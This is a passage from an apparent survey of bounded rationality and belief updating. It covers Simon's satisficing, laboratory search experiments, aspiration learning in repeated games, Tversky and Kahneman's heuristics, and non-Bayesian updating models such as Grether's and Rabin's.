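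Simon had anticipated this argument. He agreed that if pay-offs and search costs could be measured in the same units, one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence. But he replied that the agent generally doesn't know these costs and has no weights for trading one goal against another. Later models of rational inattention, in which the agent decides how much attention is worthwhile, face the same objection.

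By 1976 Simon had stated the disagreement more generally. Behaviour is *substantively rational* if it is the right way to achieve a given goal under given conditions, so the goal is the only thing about the agent that matters. It is *procedurally rational* if it results from appropriate deliberation. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough of every nutrient. The substantively rational answer is the diet itself, while procedural rationality concerns how to find it and how much work that takes. The difference is large for a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities, because he has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. He needs a method that finds a good route in reasonable time, and advice to take the best route doesn't give him one.

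Simon conceded that one could redescribe searching for a good enough option as optimal by adding a cost of computation, but he thought this missed the shift from describing the best solution to devising a workable way of finding an acceptable one. He also used "satisficing" for simplifying a problem until one can solve it exactly. He and his colleagues had done this to plan production and staffing in factories. They assumed that costs were quadratic, which made the optimum easy to compute, and hoped that the model's best decision would be a good one in the factory. By that standard, someone who applies Savage's theory to a small world and hopes that the answer will be good enough in the large one is also satisficing.

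An economist can still use Friedman's "as if" defence and say that it doesn't matter whether the seller knows her costs. Researchers can test this defence by checking whether people's stopping points change with circumstances in the same ways as the optimal reservation level.

### Testing it in the laboratory

A satisficer's final choices reveal very little. Someone who picks restaurant B from a list one day and restaurant A from the same list the next may have found both good enough and noticed them in a different order. *Search, choice, and revealed preference* (Caplin and Dean, 2011) shows that any pattern of final choices fits the model unless the theorist adds assumptions, such as a fixed order of search. Simon's paper contains no such assumption for most problems. Offers for a house arrive in a definite order, but Simon admitted that "we have no theory" of which move a chess player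 will examine first when she has two ways to force mate.

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), got round this by recording people's provisional choices as well as their final ones. Their subjects, undergraduates at New York University, saw lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was a sum of money written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out its value took some effort. Most amounts were small, with an average of about $4, and the subjects knew how the amounts were distributed.

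In an ordinary version with no time limit, 22 subjects made 657 choices and missed the best option 38% of the time, giving up an average of $3.12 per round. In the main version, 76 subjects faced 1,066 lists and could change their selection at any time during two minutes. The computer paid them for the option they had selected at a randomly chosen moment in those two minutes, so it was in their interest to switch as soon as they found a better option.

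If people evaluate options one at a time and keep the best, each new selection should be worth more than the last. This was true of about 95% of selections with the easy sums and 84% with the hard ones. The selections of 68 of the 76 subjects fitted the pattern clearly better than random switching would. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these 68 people stopped searching each type of list.

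| Options | Operations in each sum | Rounds in which subjects missed the best option | Estimated stopping level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | $9.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | $11.18 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | $15.54 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | $10.84 |

With these levels, the rule "stop above, continue below" accounts for about 86% of decisions with easy sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping. The levels were estimated from the same decisions, so this isn't quite a prediction, but the obvious rival explanations do worse. If people searched for a fixed time, those who found a valuable option at once would have kept looking as long as everyone else, but they stopped early. If people looked at every option and just made arithmetic mistakes, they would often have switched to worse options, but they seldom did. An arithmetic-error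 model fitted to the data also predicts that people would miss the best of 40 hard options 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

These results don't distinguish Simon's account from Stigler's, since both expect people to stop at a reservation level. The differences between the rows are more informative. People stopped at lower values when the sums were harder, as they should if checking an option is costly. But they also held out for higher values when the list was longer, whereas in the optimal model the level depends on the cost of checking one more option, not on how many are left. For the stopping levels with easy sums to be optimal, checking an option would have to cost about 36 cents in a list of 10 and 8 cents in a list of 40. The optimal level should also have fallen during each round, because further search became less likely to affect the payment, but Caplin and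 colleagues found no sign that people's stopping levels fell.

They suggest that people may have brought a habit from everyday life, where looking further through a long list is a way to learn what is available. This is only a conjecture, but it fits Simon's idea of a rule that works tolerably in many situations and that people don't recalculate for each one. Another experiment is less favourable to him. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found a stopping rule with features of both satisficing and optimal search.

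Laboratory experiments can also show the missing order of search. In the main version, about half of the subjects searched from the top of the screen down, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. A theorist can therefore predict some mistakes from the layout of the screen, but there is no comparable rule for someone looking for a job or a house. Evidence from such settings was scarce for a long time. When Simon reviewed it in 1976, he named two field studies, one of an investment officer at a trust and one of management graduates looking for jobs, and said he couldn't supply many more recent ones.

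### Aspirations in a repeated game

In a game, one player's aspiration affects what the other player gets. *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) studies two satisficers who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who each maximise their pay-off in the current round get 1 each.

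The satisficers don't reason about any of this. Napel (2002), in *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, who applies the same rule to bargaining, notes that they need not even know that there is another player. Each repeats the previous action if it paid at least as much as the aspiration level. Otherwise the player may switch, and is more likely to do so the larger the shortfall. The aspiration then moves towards the latest pay-off:

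new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × pay-off,

where λ is between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 means that aspirations change slowly. Once in a while a random shock, or tremble, shifts a player's aspiration.

Karandikar and colleagues prove that if aspirations change slowly enough and trembles are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run. To see why, suppose they have been cooperating and both aspire to 3. A tremble raises Ann's aspiration a little, so she tries defecting and gets 4. Bob gets 0, is dissatisfied, and soon defects as well. Now both get 1 while still aspiring to about 3, so they keep switching until they happen to cooperate in the same round. Then both are content again. If their aspirations fell quickly, they might settle for 1 before they both cooperated again.

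Mutual defection is much less stable. If both aspire to 1 and a tremble raises Ann's aspiration slightly, she may try cooperating. Bob then earns 4 in that round, which raises his aspiration too. When Ann goes back to defecting, neither is satisfied with 1, and they may both try cooperating in the same round.

The players reach this result without trust, threats or any forecast of what the other will do. But the result depends on how the theorist models aspirations, which Simon left open. Without trembles, the starting point can determine the outcome. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, report that in a version of the dilemma with more players and actions, satisficers without trembles reach a good outcome if their initial aspirations are high enough. With trembles, the starting point eventually stops mattering, but this can take a very long time if trembles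 are rare and aspirations move slowly.

Other reasonable assumptions about aspirations lead to different predictions. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, hold aspirations fixed during play and require them to match what players earn on average. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable. In Cho and Matsui's *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005), players compare each pay-off with the average of all their past pay-offs, and end up cooperating only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest. A theorist who knows only that two people are satisficing therefore can't predict whether they will cooperate.

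## How people judge probabilities: Tversky and Kahneman

A satisficer can sell a house without assigning probabilities, but people do judge how likely things are. In the 1960s, psychologists began comparing these judgements with Bayes' rule. Ward Edwards, who pioneered this work, thought that people roughly followed the rule but revised their opinions too little when they received new evidence. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman came to think that people did not follow it even approximately.

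### Edwards's cautious Bayesians

One of Edwards's examples has two urns, each filled with millions of poker chips. In one urn 70% of the chips are red and 30% are blue, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue ones from it. Benjamin reports that most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, when the correct answer is 97%. The answer would be 70% after a single red chip, so a person who says 70% after twelve draws has in effect learned nothing from the other eleven.

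In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) varied the prior probabilities, the amount and strength of the evidence, the payments and the way people gave their answers across three experiments. People usually revised their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires. This shortfall was about the same whatever the priors and the amount of evidence, and it was smaller when each piece of evidence was weaker.

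Edwards called this pattern conservatism. Benjamin calls it underinference and uses "conservatism" only for one theory of why it happens. In his 1968 paper *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards described people's changes of opinion as "very orderly" and usually proportional to the Bayesian ones. Errors that regular can be corrected, and he went on to design computer programs that would apply Bayes' rule to people's judgements of the evidence. Other psychologists were also optimistic. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments, in which Peterson and Beach treated the mind as an intuitive statistician and concluded that probability theory was a good basis for models of human inference.

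Tversky had studied with Edwards. In 1968–69 Kahneman invited Tversky to speak to a graduate class at the Hebrew University, where Tversky presented the work on conservatism. Kahneman didn't believe it, partly because people so often jump to conclusions in everyday life. The two met for lunch to talk about how people really judge probabilities, and that conversation led to their collaboration.

### Judging by resemblance

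Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, proposed that people judge probabilities by a few shortcuts, which they called heuristics. They compared this with how people judge distance. People tend to see a blurred object as far away. This usually works, because distant objects do look less sharp, but in poor visibility it makes things seem further away than they are.

The most important of these is representativeness. When people judge how likely something is to belong to a class or come from a source, they go by how much it resembles that class or source. People told that Steve is shy, tidy and fond of detail think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer because he sounds like a librarian. In 2002 Kahneman and Frederick described this as answering an easier question in place of the one asked.

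Edwards's cautious Bayesian uses all the right information but revises probabilities too little, whereas a person who judges by resemblance ignores some of that information. Such a person ignores the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians, because it doesn't make Steve any more like a farmer. They also ignore sample size, because a large sample doesn't resemble the population it came from any more than a small sample with the same proportions does.

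Kahneman and Tversky tested the point about sample size in 1972 with the two decks of cards. They gave different groups different samples, all with twice as many *a*'s as *b*'s. They also tried a version in which one deck was five-sixths *a*'s and the other was five-sixths *b*'s, which makes every card much stronger evidence.

| Sample | Correct answer, two-thirds decks | Median answer | Correct answer, five-sixths decks | Median answer |
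|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 80% | 68% | 96% | 70% |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 94% | 70% | 99.8% | 70% |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 99.9999% | 70% | almost 100% | 70% |

Neither sample size nor the make-up of the decks made any real difference. Benjamin suggests the median subject may simply have reported the proportion of *a*'s, which was 67% every time.

That habit is less foolish than it looks in the table. If more than half the cards are *a*'s, deck A is the likelier deck, so someone who reports the sample proportion always favours the likelier deck. The habit causes mistakes when a decision depends on how much likelier that deck is. The earlier bet on deck A, with $10 to win and $100 to lose, is worth taking only if the probability of deck A is above about 91%. This person would still refuse the bet after 60 cards, when the chance of losing is about one in a million.

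Complete indifference to sample size is an extreme result. In most of the experiments that Benjamin surveys, people gave some weight to sample size but were swayed much more by the proportion. Evans and Dusoir (1977), for instance, asked students whether 8 heads and 2 tails were stronger evidence of a biased coin than 70 heads and 30 tails. In comparisons like this, more than two-thirds chose the sample with the larger proportion of heads, although the larger sample was far stronger evidence. Benjamin also found nine papers with experiments in which only the sample size varied, and in all nine people fell further short of Bayes' rule with larger samples. This pattern fits Tversky and Kahneman's account better than it fits the constant shortfall that Phillips and Edwards reported.

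### Babies and hospitals

Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to predict samples. They told one group that 1,000 babies are born each day in a certain region, and asked on what percentage of days the number of boys would be up to 50, from 50 to 150, and so on through eleven categories. Two more groups answered the same question for 100 babies and for 10. All three groups gave the same distribution, although the correct answers are very different. Between 45% and 55% of the babies will be boys on roughly a quarter of days with 10 births, 70% of days with 100 births and nearly every day with 1,000.

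Benjamin, Moore and Rabin repeated this in 2018 with 10, 1,000 and a million coin flips. They paid people for accuracy and had each person answer for all three sample sizes, which should have made the difference in size easy to notice. The three distributions were again identical.

But Olson had found in 1976 that the answers also depend on how the experimenter groups the outcomes. When the middle category for 100 babies was 45 to 55 boys, the median answer was 40%. When it was exactly 50 boys, the median answer was 45%, although the true figure is 8%. People seem to spread probability over whatever categories they are shown. Fox and Clemen (2005) found the same effect when they asked MBA students which business school would come top of a ranking. The median probability for Wharton was 30% when it was one of six categories and 60% when it was one of two.

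This makes the birth study harder to interpret. If people give the most probability to the middle of any list of eleven categories, identical answers for 100 and 1,000 babies may be weak evidence of what they believe. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin addressed this by dividing 1,000 coin flips into five categories that were about equally likely. An even spread would then have been nearly correct, but people still gave too much probability to the middle (21%) and the two extremes (26% and 27%), and too little to the categories in between. So grouping explains part of the result, but people are also wrong about large samples.

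Tversky and Kahneman found further support with a question that had no list to fill in. They described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The answer is the smaller hospital, which would have about 55 such days, compared with 25 at the larger one. Of 95 undergraduates, 21 chose the smaller hospital, 21 chose the larger, and 53 said "about the same". Several dozen studies have found the same pattern. The 1973 conference version of Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* reports that a $1 bonus for the right answer didn't help.

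People do take sample size into account in some problems, though. Well, Pollatsek and Boyce (1990) described two places where men register for military service, one handling 25 men a day and the other 100. Only 8% of students saw that the smaller one would more often record a daily average height above six feet. But when asked which would come closer to the national average on a given day, 59% correctly chose the larger. Most students knew that larger samples are more reliable, but few saw that smaller samples therefore produce unusual averages more often.

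### Engineers and lawyers

Resemblance also doesn't depend on the prior probability, or base rate. To test whether people ignore the base rate, Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, who avoids politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

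Nobody can say exactly how strongly a liking for puzzles points to engineering. The experiment doesn't need to know, because both groups read the same text and the likelihood ratio therefore cancels out:

odds in the 70-engineer group / odds in the 30-engineer group = (70/30) / (30/70) ≈ 5.44.

If the group with 30 engineers says 50%, the other should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

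People did understand the base rates. When Kahneman and Tversky asked how likely it was that a man was an engineer, without describing him, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. But people ignored the base rates when they were given a description that was no help in deciding whether the man was an engineer. Dick was described as 30, married, able, motivated and well liked, and the median answer in both groups was 50%.

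The result for informative descriptions like Jack's has held up well, although in some later experiments people gave the base rate some weight, but too little. The result for Dick is less certain, since Benjamin lists several studies that found it and several in which people correctly stayed at the base rate.

It is less certain that people neglect base rates because they judge by resemblance. In the best-known problem of this kind, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The correct probability that it was Green is 41%, but the most common answer in Bar-Hillel's 1980 study was 80%, which ignores the base rate. The problem contains no stereotype that a cab could resemble. Bar-Hillel thought that people ignore base rates that seem less relevant to the case than the other evidence, and people do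 use the base rate more when told that 85% of cab *accidents* involve Blue cabs. The review *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* also treats neglect of base rates and sample size as distinct from representativeness.

Another study from the 1973 paper gives better evidence that people judge probability by resemblance. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student who makes corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to their typical students, and 114 psychology graduate students ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The two average rankings correlated at 0.97. Over 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, which counted as one field and which a third group had estimated to be about three times as large as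 computer science. Yet the psychology students expected predictions from personality tests like those behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

### Availability and anchoring

People using the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have *r* as their third letter than begin with *r*, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letters. Similarly, ten people can form 45 different committees of two and 45 of eight, since choosing two members is the same as choosing eight to leave out. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate these numbers, the median estimates were 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight, because small committees are easier to imagine.

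Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for people who saw 65, and paying subjects for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

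Anchoring can make people either too sure or too cautious. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to give values they were 90% confident were above, or below, quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds directly. Those odds should have been 9 to 1, but the median was 3 to 1. Compared with the true quantities, the first group's answers were overconfident and the second group's were underconfident. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the first group starting from a best guess and the second from even odds. Someone in Edwards's experiments who started at 50% and adjusted too little would also have looked like a cautious Bayesian.

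### Gigerenzer's objections

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticised this line of research in 1996, arguing among other things that many of the errors shrink when the questions are about frequencies. The cab problem suggests why. Of every 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of them Green. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness calls Green really are Green. These counts already include the base rate, so the reader doesn't have to apply it separately.

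Kahneman and Tversky agreed in a reply the same year, noting that they had made the point themselves in 1983, but argued that the errors mostly persist. Later evidence largely supports them. Barbey and Sloman reviewed the research on base rates in 2007 and concluded that presenting information as frequencies reduces base-rate neglect but doesn't eliminate it.

The two sides also argued about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2001 Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman ran a joint experiment to settle whether frequency questions remove the error. Cheng, Fong and colleagues have since repeated it with 1,032 people and still found the error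 for Linda. But Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found it much less often when people had money at stake or worked in teams.

Gigerenzer also put more emphasis on how well simple rules can work. A rule may suit the situations in which people normally use it, as random wandering suited Simon's organism when food was plentiful. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that heuristics are generally "quite useful", so the disagreement is partly about how often they mislead. Their experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because they chose problems in which resemblance and probability favour different answers.

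### From a heuristic to a number

Gigerenzer's other complaint, which matters more to economists, was that the heuristics were so vague that, after the event, "one of them can be fitted to almost any experimental result". Kahneman and Tversky had answered in 1972 that resemblance is hard to define but easy to judge, and that people often agree about it. The Tom W. study used this by having separate groups judge similarity and probability, but a theorist can't run a survey for every situation in a model.

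Even in the card problem, it can be unclear which sample is more representative of a deck. Two *a*'s in two draws and four *a*'s in six are equally strong evidence for the deck with two-thirds *a*'s. Four out of six matches that deck's proportions exactly, but two out of two looks less like the other deck. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects gave higher probabilities after more lopsided samples. Grether found in 1980 that exact matches had extra influence, but his two similar experiments in 1992 gave much less clear-cut results.

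The heuristics can also conflict. Suppose a company with years of steady earnings reports one spectacular quarter. Investors may think the company looks like a fast-growing one and become too optimistic, or they may start from their old opinion and adjust it too little. An economist who knows only the list of heuristics can explain either reaction afterwards. To predict the share price, she needs to know what probability investors will give to continued growth, and the list has no formula for calculating it.

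## Updating rules that reweight evidence and priors

Many economists turn evidence into a predicted belief with a formula from David Grether's 1980 experiment, *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*. It is Bayes' rule in odds form with two exponents added:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)ᶜ × (prior odds)ᵈ.

Strictly, as Benjamin points out, Grether wrote down a regression equation, and this rule is the model behind it. Taking logarithms gives

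log(posterior odds) = c × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(prior odds),

so a researcher who varies the evidence and the priors can estimate c and d from people's answers.

### Two separate weights

In Bayes' rule, the exponent on the likelihood ratio, c, and the exponent on the prior odds, d, both equal 1. If c is below 1, the agent treats evidence as weaker than it is, which is underinference. With c = ½, for example, the agent treats evidence that favours a hypothesis by 16 to 1 as favouring it by only 4 to 1. If d is below 1, the agent treats the prior odds as closer to even than they are, which is base-rate neglect. Exponents above 1 produce the opposite errors.

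The same person can show both underinference and base-rate neglect, because c and d are separate weights and both can be too low. Suppose someone with c = 0.7 and d = 0.4 faces the cab problem, in which 15% of cabs are Green and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab was Green. She should start with prior odds on Green of 0.18 and multiply them by 4. Instead she treats the prior odds as 0.5 and multiplies them by 2.6. She ends up at 57%, when the correct answer is 41%. Her estimate is too high even though she gives the witness's report too little weight, because she also gives the base rate too little weight.

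If the witness says "Blue" instead, the same person puts the chance of Blue at 84%. The correct answer is 96%, and with no witness she would have said 85%. The report in favour of Blue has made her slightly less sure of Blue, which Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin call the moderation effect. Benjamin finds this odd prediction of the formula in data that Griffin and Tversky published in 1992. They told people that state A had a prior probability of 90%, and that an *a* had a 60% chance under A and a 40% chance under B. After seven *a*'s and three *b*'s, the median answer was 85%, when it should have risen to 98%. After five of each, the evidence cancels out and the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median was 60%, which implies a d of about 0.18.

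### One exponent for each problem

When the priors are equal, d (the weight on the priors) drops out, and any error must come from c (the weight on the evidence). That makes it easy to fit the rule to the median answers in Kahneman and Tversky's card problem, which were 68% for the smallest sample from the two-thirds decks and 70% in every other case.

| Sample | c, two-thirds decks | c, five-sixths decks |
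|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 0.06 | 0.03 |

People gave practically the same answer six times, and c fell by a factor of about twenty, so c is not a fixed trait that a researcher can measure in one problem and use in another. The value of 0.54 from the six-card problem would predict an answer of 99.9% after sixty cards, but the median answer was 70%. Benjamin uses c and d only to describe how far people depart from Bayes' rule in a given problem.

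Averages still show which errors are common. Benjamin pooled 16 papers in which people saw a whole sample at once, drawn from one of two mirror-image sources, and then gave one answer. For the problems with equal priors, he fitted a line relating the logarithm of people's odds to the logarithm of the correct odds. Its slope, which is an average c, was 0.20. It was 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. An agent with c = 0.38 would answer 74% in the twelve-card problem, where the right answer is 94%.

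For samples of one draw, c was much higher, averaging 0.70 overall and 0.86 with payment. These figures are compatible with a slope of 0.20 because the slope depends most on the problems with the most extreme correct answers. These problems tend to have large samples, where people underinfer most. Underinference also gets worse when the two sources differ more, as it did in the five-sixths decks.

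Benjamin estimated that the weight on priors, d, averaged 0.60 overall and 0.43 in the experiments with payment. So paid subjects used the evidence better but the priors worse. Grether (1980), by contrast, found clear neglect of base rates only among subjects who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. Payment has a clearer effect on careless answers. In *Testing Bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic* (1992), Grether reports that the number of incoherent responses tripled when subjects weren't paid for accuracy.

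Training gives another reason not to treat c as a trait. Benjamin describes a 1975 experiment in which Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct answer after each of 60 problems. The underinference disappeared, mostly within ten problems. The subjects then got a new kind of problem, which untrained people tend to answer correctly. They overinferred on it because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence.

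### Why people underinfer

Psychologists have had three explanations for underinference since the 1960s, and Benjamin thinks there is some evidence for each.

People may misjudge how likely different samples are. If they think that 40 *a*'s and 20 *b*'s could easily come from deck B, they are reasonable not to be sure of deck A. In 1968 Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 students how likely various samples were, and found that the students' inferences nearly always matched Bayes' rule applied to these mistaken beliefs. But such mistakes can't easily explain a c below 1 after a single card, unless people doubt that a card from a deck with two-thirds *a*'s has a two-thirds chance of being an *a*.

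People may also find it hard to combine evidence with what they already believe, as Edwards thought, or they may dislike giving any answer close to certainty. Dislike of certainty can't be the full explanation. Griffin and Tversky showed people samples of 3 *a*'s out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. Each sample has three more *a*'s than *b*'s, so the correct answer is the same. People who merely avoided extreme numbers would have given the same answer each time, but the answers became more cautious as the samples grew.

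### Evidence that arrives piece by piece

In many experiments people see one draw at a time and state a new probability after each. Benjamin combined the estimates from papers of this kind and got an average c of 0.53 and an average d of 0.88. Estimates of c in individual papers ranged from 0.25 to 1.23. People also differed greatly from one another. In several of the experiments, between a third and a half of the subjects didn't change their answer when they saw a new draw. Coutts concluded that these people accounted for the underinference, but other researchers still found it after leaving them out.

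A value of d below 1 has a larger effect here than in a one-shot problem, because each draw becomes part of the prior for the next and the agent discounts it again at every update. With d = 0.88, a card keeps only 28% of its original weight after ten more updates. With the same d and c = 0.53, an agent who sees only *a*'s from the two-thirds decks will never assign deck A a probability above 96%. The order of the draws also matters. With c = 1 and d = 0.6, an *a* followed by a *b* leaves the probability of deck A at 43%, while a *b* followed by an *a* leaves it at 57%.

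Troutman and Shanteau found in 1977 that people may discount old evidence even when they receive no new evidence. Their subjects saw two beads and put the chance that they came from one box at 69.9% on average. The experimenter then drew a "sample" of no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%.

### Conservative updating

Another way to model caution is to average the probabilities themselves. In conservative updating,

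new belief = (1 − g) × old belief + g × Bayesian posterior,

where g is between 0 and 1. With g = 1 the agent is Bayesian, and with g = 0 it never learns. As long as g doesn't depend on what the evidence turns out to be, this rule keeps the averaging property of Bayes' rule, but its result depends on how the evidence is grouped. For two cards the difference was a single percentage point, but it grows. Suppose an agent with g = ½ starts at 50% and sees ten *a*'s from the two-thirds decks.

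| How the ten *a*'s arrive | Final probability of deck A |
|---|---|
| All at once | 75% |
| In two batches of five | 86% |
| One at a time | 96% |
| Bayesian agent, any grouping | 99.9% |

An agent who updates once from 50% cannot get past 75%, even with a million *a*'s, because half the weight stays on the old belief. Each further update halves that weight.

Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, offer a psychological account of the rule. Their agent has a view of how she ought to respond to each possible observation, but once she sees one, she is tempted to read it differently and ends up with a compromise between the two views. She knows this about herself, so she may pay to have fewer options later, much as a dieter might prefer a restaurant with no dessert menu. A Bayesian agent would never pay to lose options, so the theory can be tested on this behaviour as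 well as on stated probabilities. The framework also covers overreaction, if the agent is tempted to give the data too much weight.

### Rules that don't depend on grouping

Grether's rule avoids the grouping problem when d = 1. Each *a* then multiplies the odds on deck A by 2ᶜ, so ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ᶜ whether they come together or separately. Cripps calls rules of this kind divisible. They transform the belief, apply Bayes' rule, and then reverse the transformation. For c = ½ the transformation squares the odds. An agent with odds of 4 to 1 squares them to get 16, doubles that to 32 for an *a* card, and takes the square root to get about 5.7. Grether's rule gives the same answer by multiplying 4 by the square root of 2.

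Divisible rules can be much stranger than this. In another of Cripps's examples, evidence shifts the quantity 1/p − 1/(1 − p) by a fixed amount, where p is the belief. With the simplest choice of scale, an *a* card moves the agent from 50% to 58%, but from 90% to only 90.6%, when a Bayesian would go from 90% to 95%. The agent responds readily to evidence when its belief is near 50% and very little when it is almost certain, yet its final belief never depends on how the evidence is divided up.

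Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, notes that some statisticians recommend a c below 1 with d = 1 as a safeguard, because the model behind the likelihoods might be wrong. He derives Grether's rule from an agent who chooses a belief that stays close to the prior and also fits the data. How much the agent cares about fit determines the ratio of c to d, and a dislike of certainty lowers both. By this account, Benjamin's averages for one-at-a-time evidence describe someone who trusts the data about 60% as much as a Bayesian would and slightly dislikes certainty. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, also derive the rule from an agent who changes beliefs as little as the news allows, given a suitable measure of distance. These derivations give the rule a stronger theoretical basis, but they don't explain why the exponents change so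 much from one card problem to the next.

People don't seem to follow a divisible rule, though one is convenient for theorists. Benjamin found two papers that tested this directly. Kraemer and Weber showed some people three *a*'s and two *b*'s together, and others the three *a*'s and then the two *b*'s. The average answers differed slightly. Shu and Wu presented ten signals one, two or five at a time and also got different answers. Conservative updating allows for such differences. But it predicts that evidence in one direction will have more effect when it arrives in small pieces, and the older experiments disagree about whether it does.

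### Believers in the law of small numbers

Grether's exponents describe errors without explaining them. In *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (2002), Matthew Rabin started from an explanation, which is that people believe even a small sample should look like the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman had jokingly named this belief the "law of small numbers".

Rabin's agent applies Bayes' rule to a mistaken picture of how the signals arise. The draws are independent, but the agent thinks they come from a small pack without replacement. Suppose the imagined pack for deck A has four *a*'s and two *b*'s. After one *a*, three of the five remaining cards are *a*'s, so an agent who knows that the deck is A puts the probability of another *a* at 60% instead of 67%. This is the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that a *b* is due. To keep the model simple, Rabin has the agent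 imagine a fresh pack after every two draws.

The same mistake makes the agent overinfer when it doesn't know the deck. It thinks that two *a*'s in a row have a probability of 4/6 × 3/5 = 2/5 under deck A and 2/6 × 1/5 = 1/15 under deck B. The likelihood ratio is then 6, when it should be 4, and the agent puts deck A at 86% instead of 80%. Suppose that every fund manager has an even chance of a good year, but an investor thinks each manager's results are drawn without replacement from a deck of two good years and two bad ones. The investor expects one manager in six to have two good years in a row, but one in four does. Because she sees more streaks than she expects from luck, she may well conclude that some managers are unusually skilled, even though none is.

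Rabin's model is more reliable for predicting what people expect next from a source they know than for predicting what they conclude about a source they don't know. There is good evidence for the first kind of prediction. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin found that after nine heads in a row, people thought another head was only about half as likely as a tail. The second kind fits the laboratory evidence badly. For eight *a*'s and four *b*'s, Rabin's agent gives odds of 36 to 1, or 97%, which is above the correct 94%, while the median subject said 70%. Benjamin was surprised to find that people mostly infer too little even from small samples.

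### Misreading contrary evidence

In *First Impressions Matter* (1999), Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled confirmatory bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Their agent starts out believing that two states are equally likely, and it reads signals correctly whenever its belief is exactly 50%. When it favours one state, it still reads supporting signals correctly but has probability q of misreading each contrary signal as support. It doesn't know that it misreads signals, and applies Bayes' rule to what it thinks it saw.

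Suppose the deck is A and q is 0.4. One time in three the first card is a *b*, and the agent starts to favour deck B. The next card is a *b* with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/3 × 0.4 it is an *a* that the agent mistakes for a *b*. The agent therefore perceives a *b* 60% of the time, although only a third of the cards are *b*'s, and its confidence in the wrong deck tends to grow. A run of *a*'s may still bring it back to 50%, but often this never happens. About 18% of agents with q = 0.4 end up practically certain that the deck is B. In this example, permanent error is possible whenever q is above ¼. Below that, the agent eventually becomes confident that the deck is A.

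More evidence doesn't help an agent who already favours the wrong hypothesis. Two agents with the same prior who see the same evidence can also reach opposite conclusions, because one happened to misread a piece of it that the other read correctly. Neither Grether's rule nor conservative updating can produce this disagreement, since each gives a single posterior for a given prior and set of evidence.

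A bias like this gives early signals extra influence, and several experiments have found that signals at the start of a sequence count for more than those in the middle. Several others have found that the latest signals count for more than those in the middle, as they would under base-rate neglect. The two biases could operate at once, but Benjamin knew of no experiment designed to detect both.

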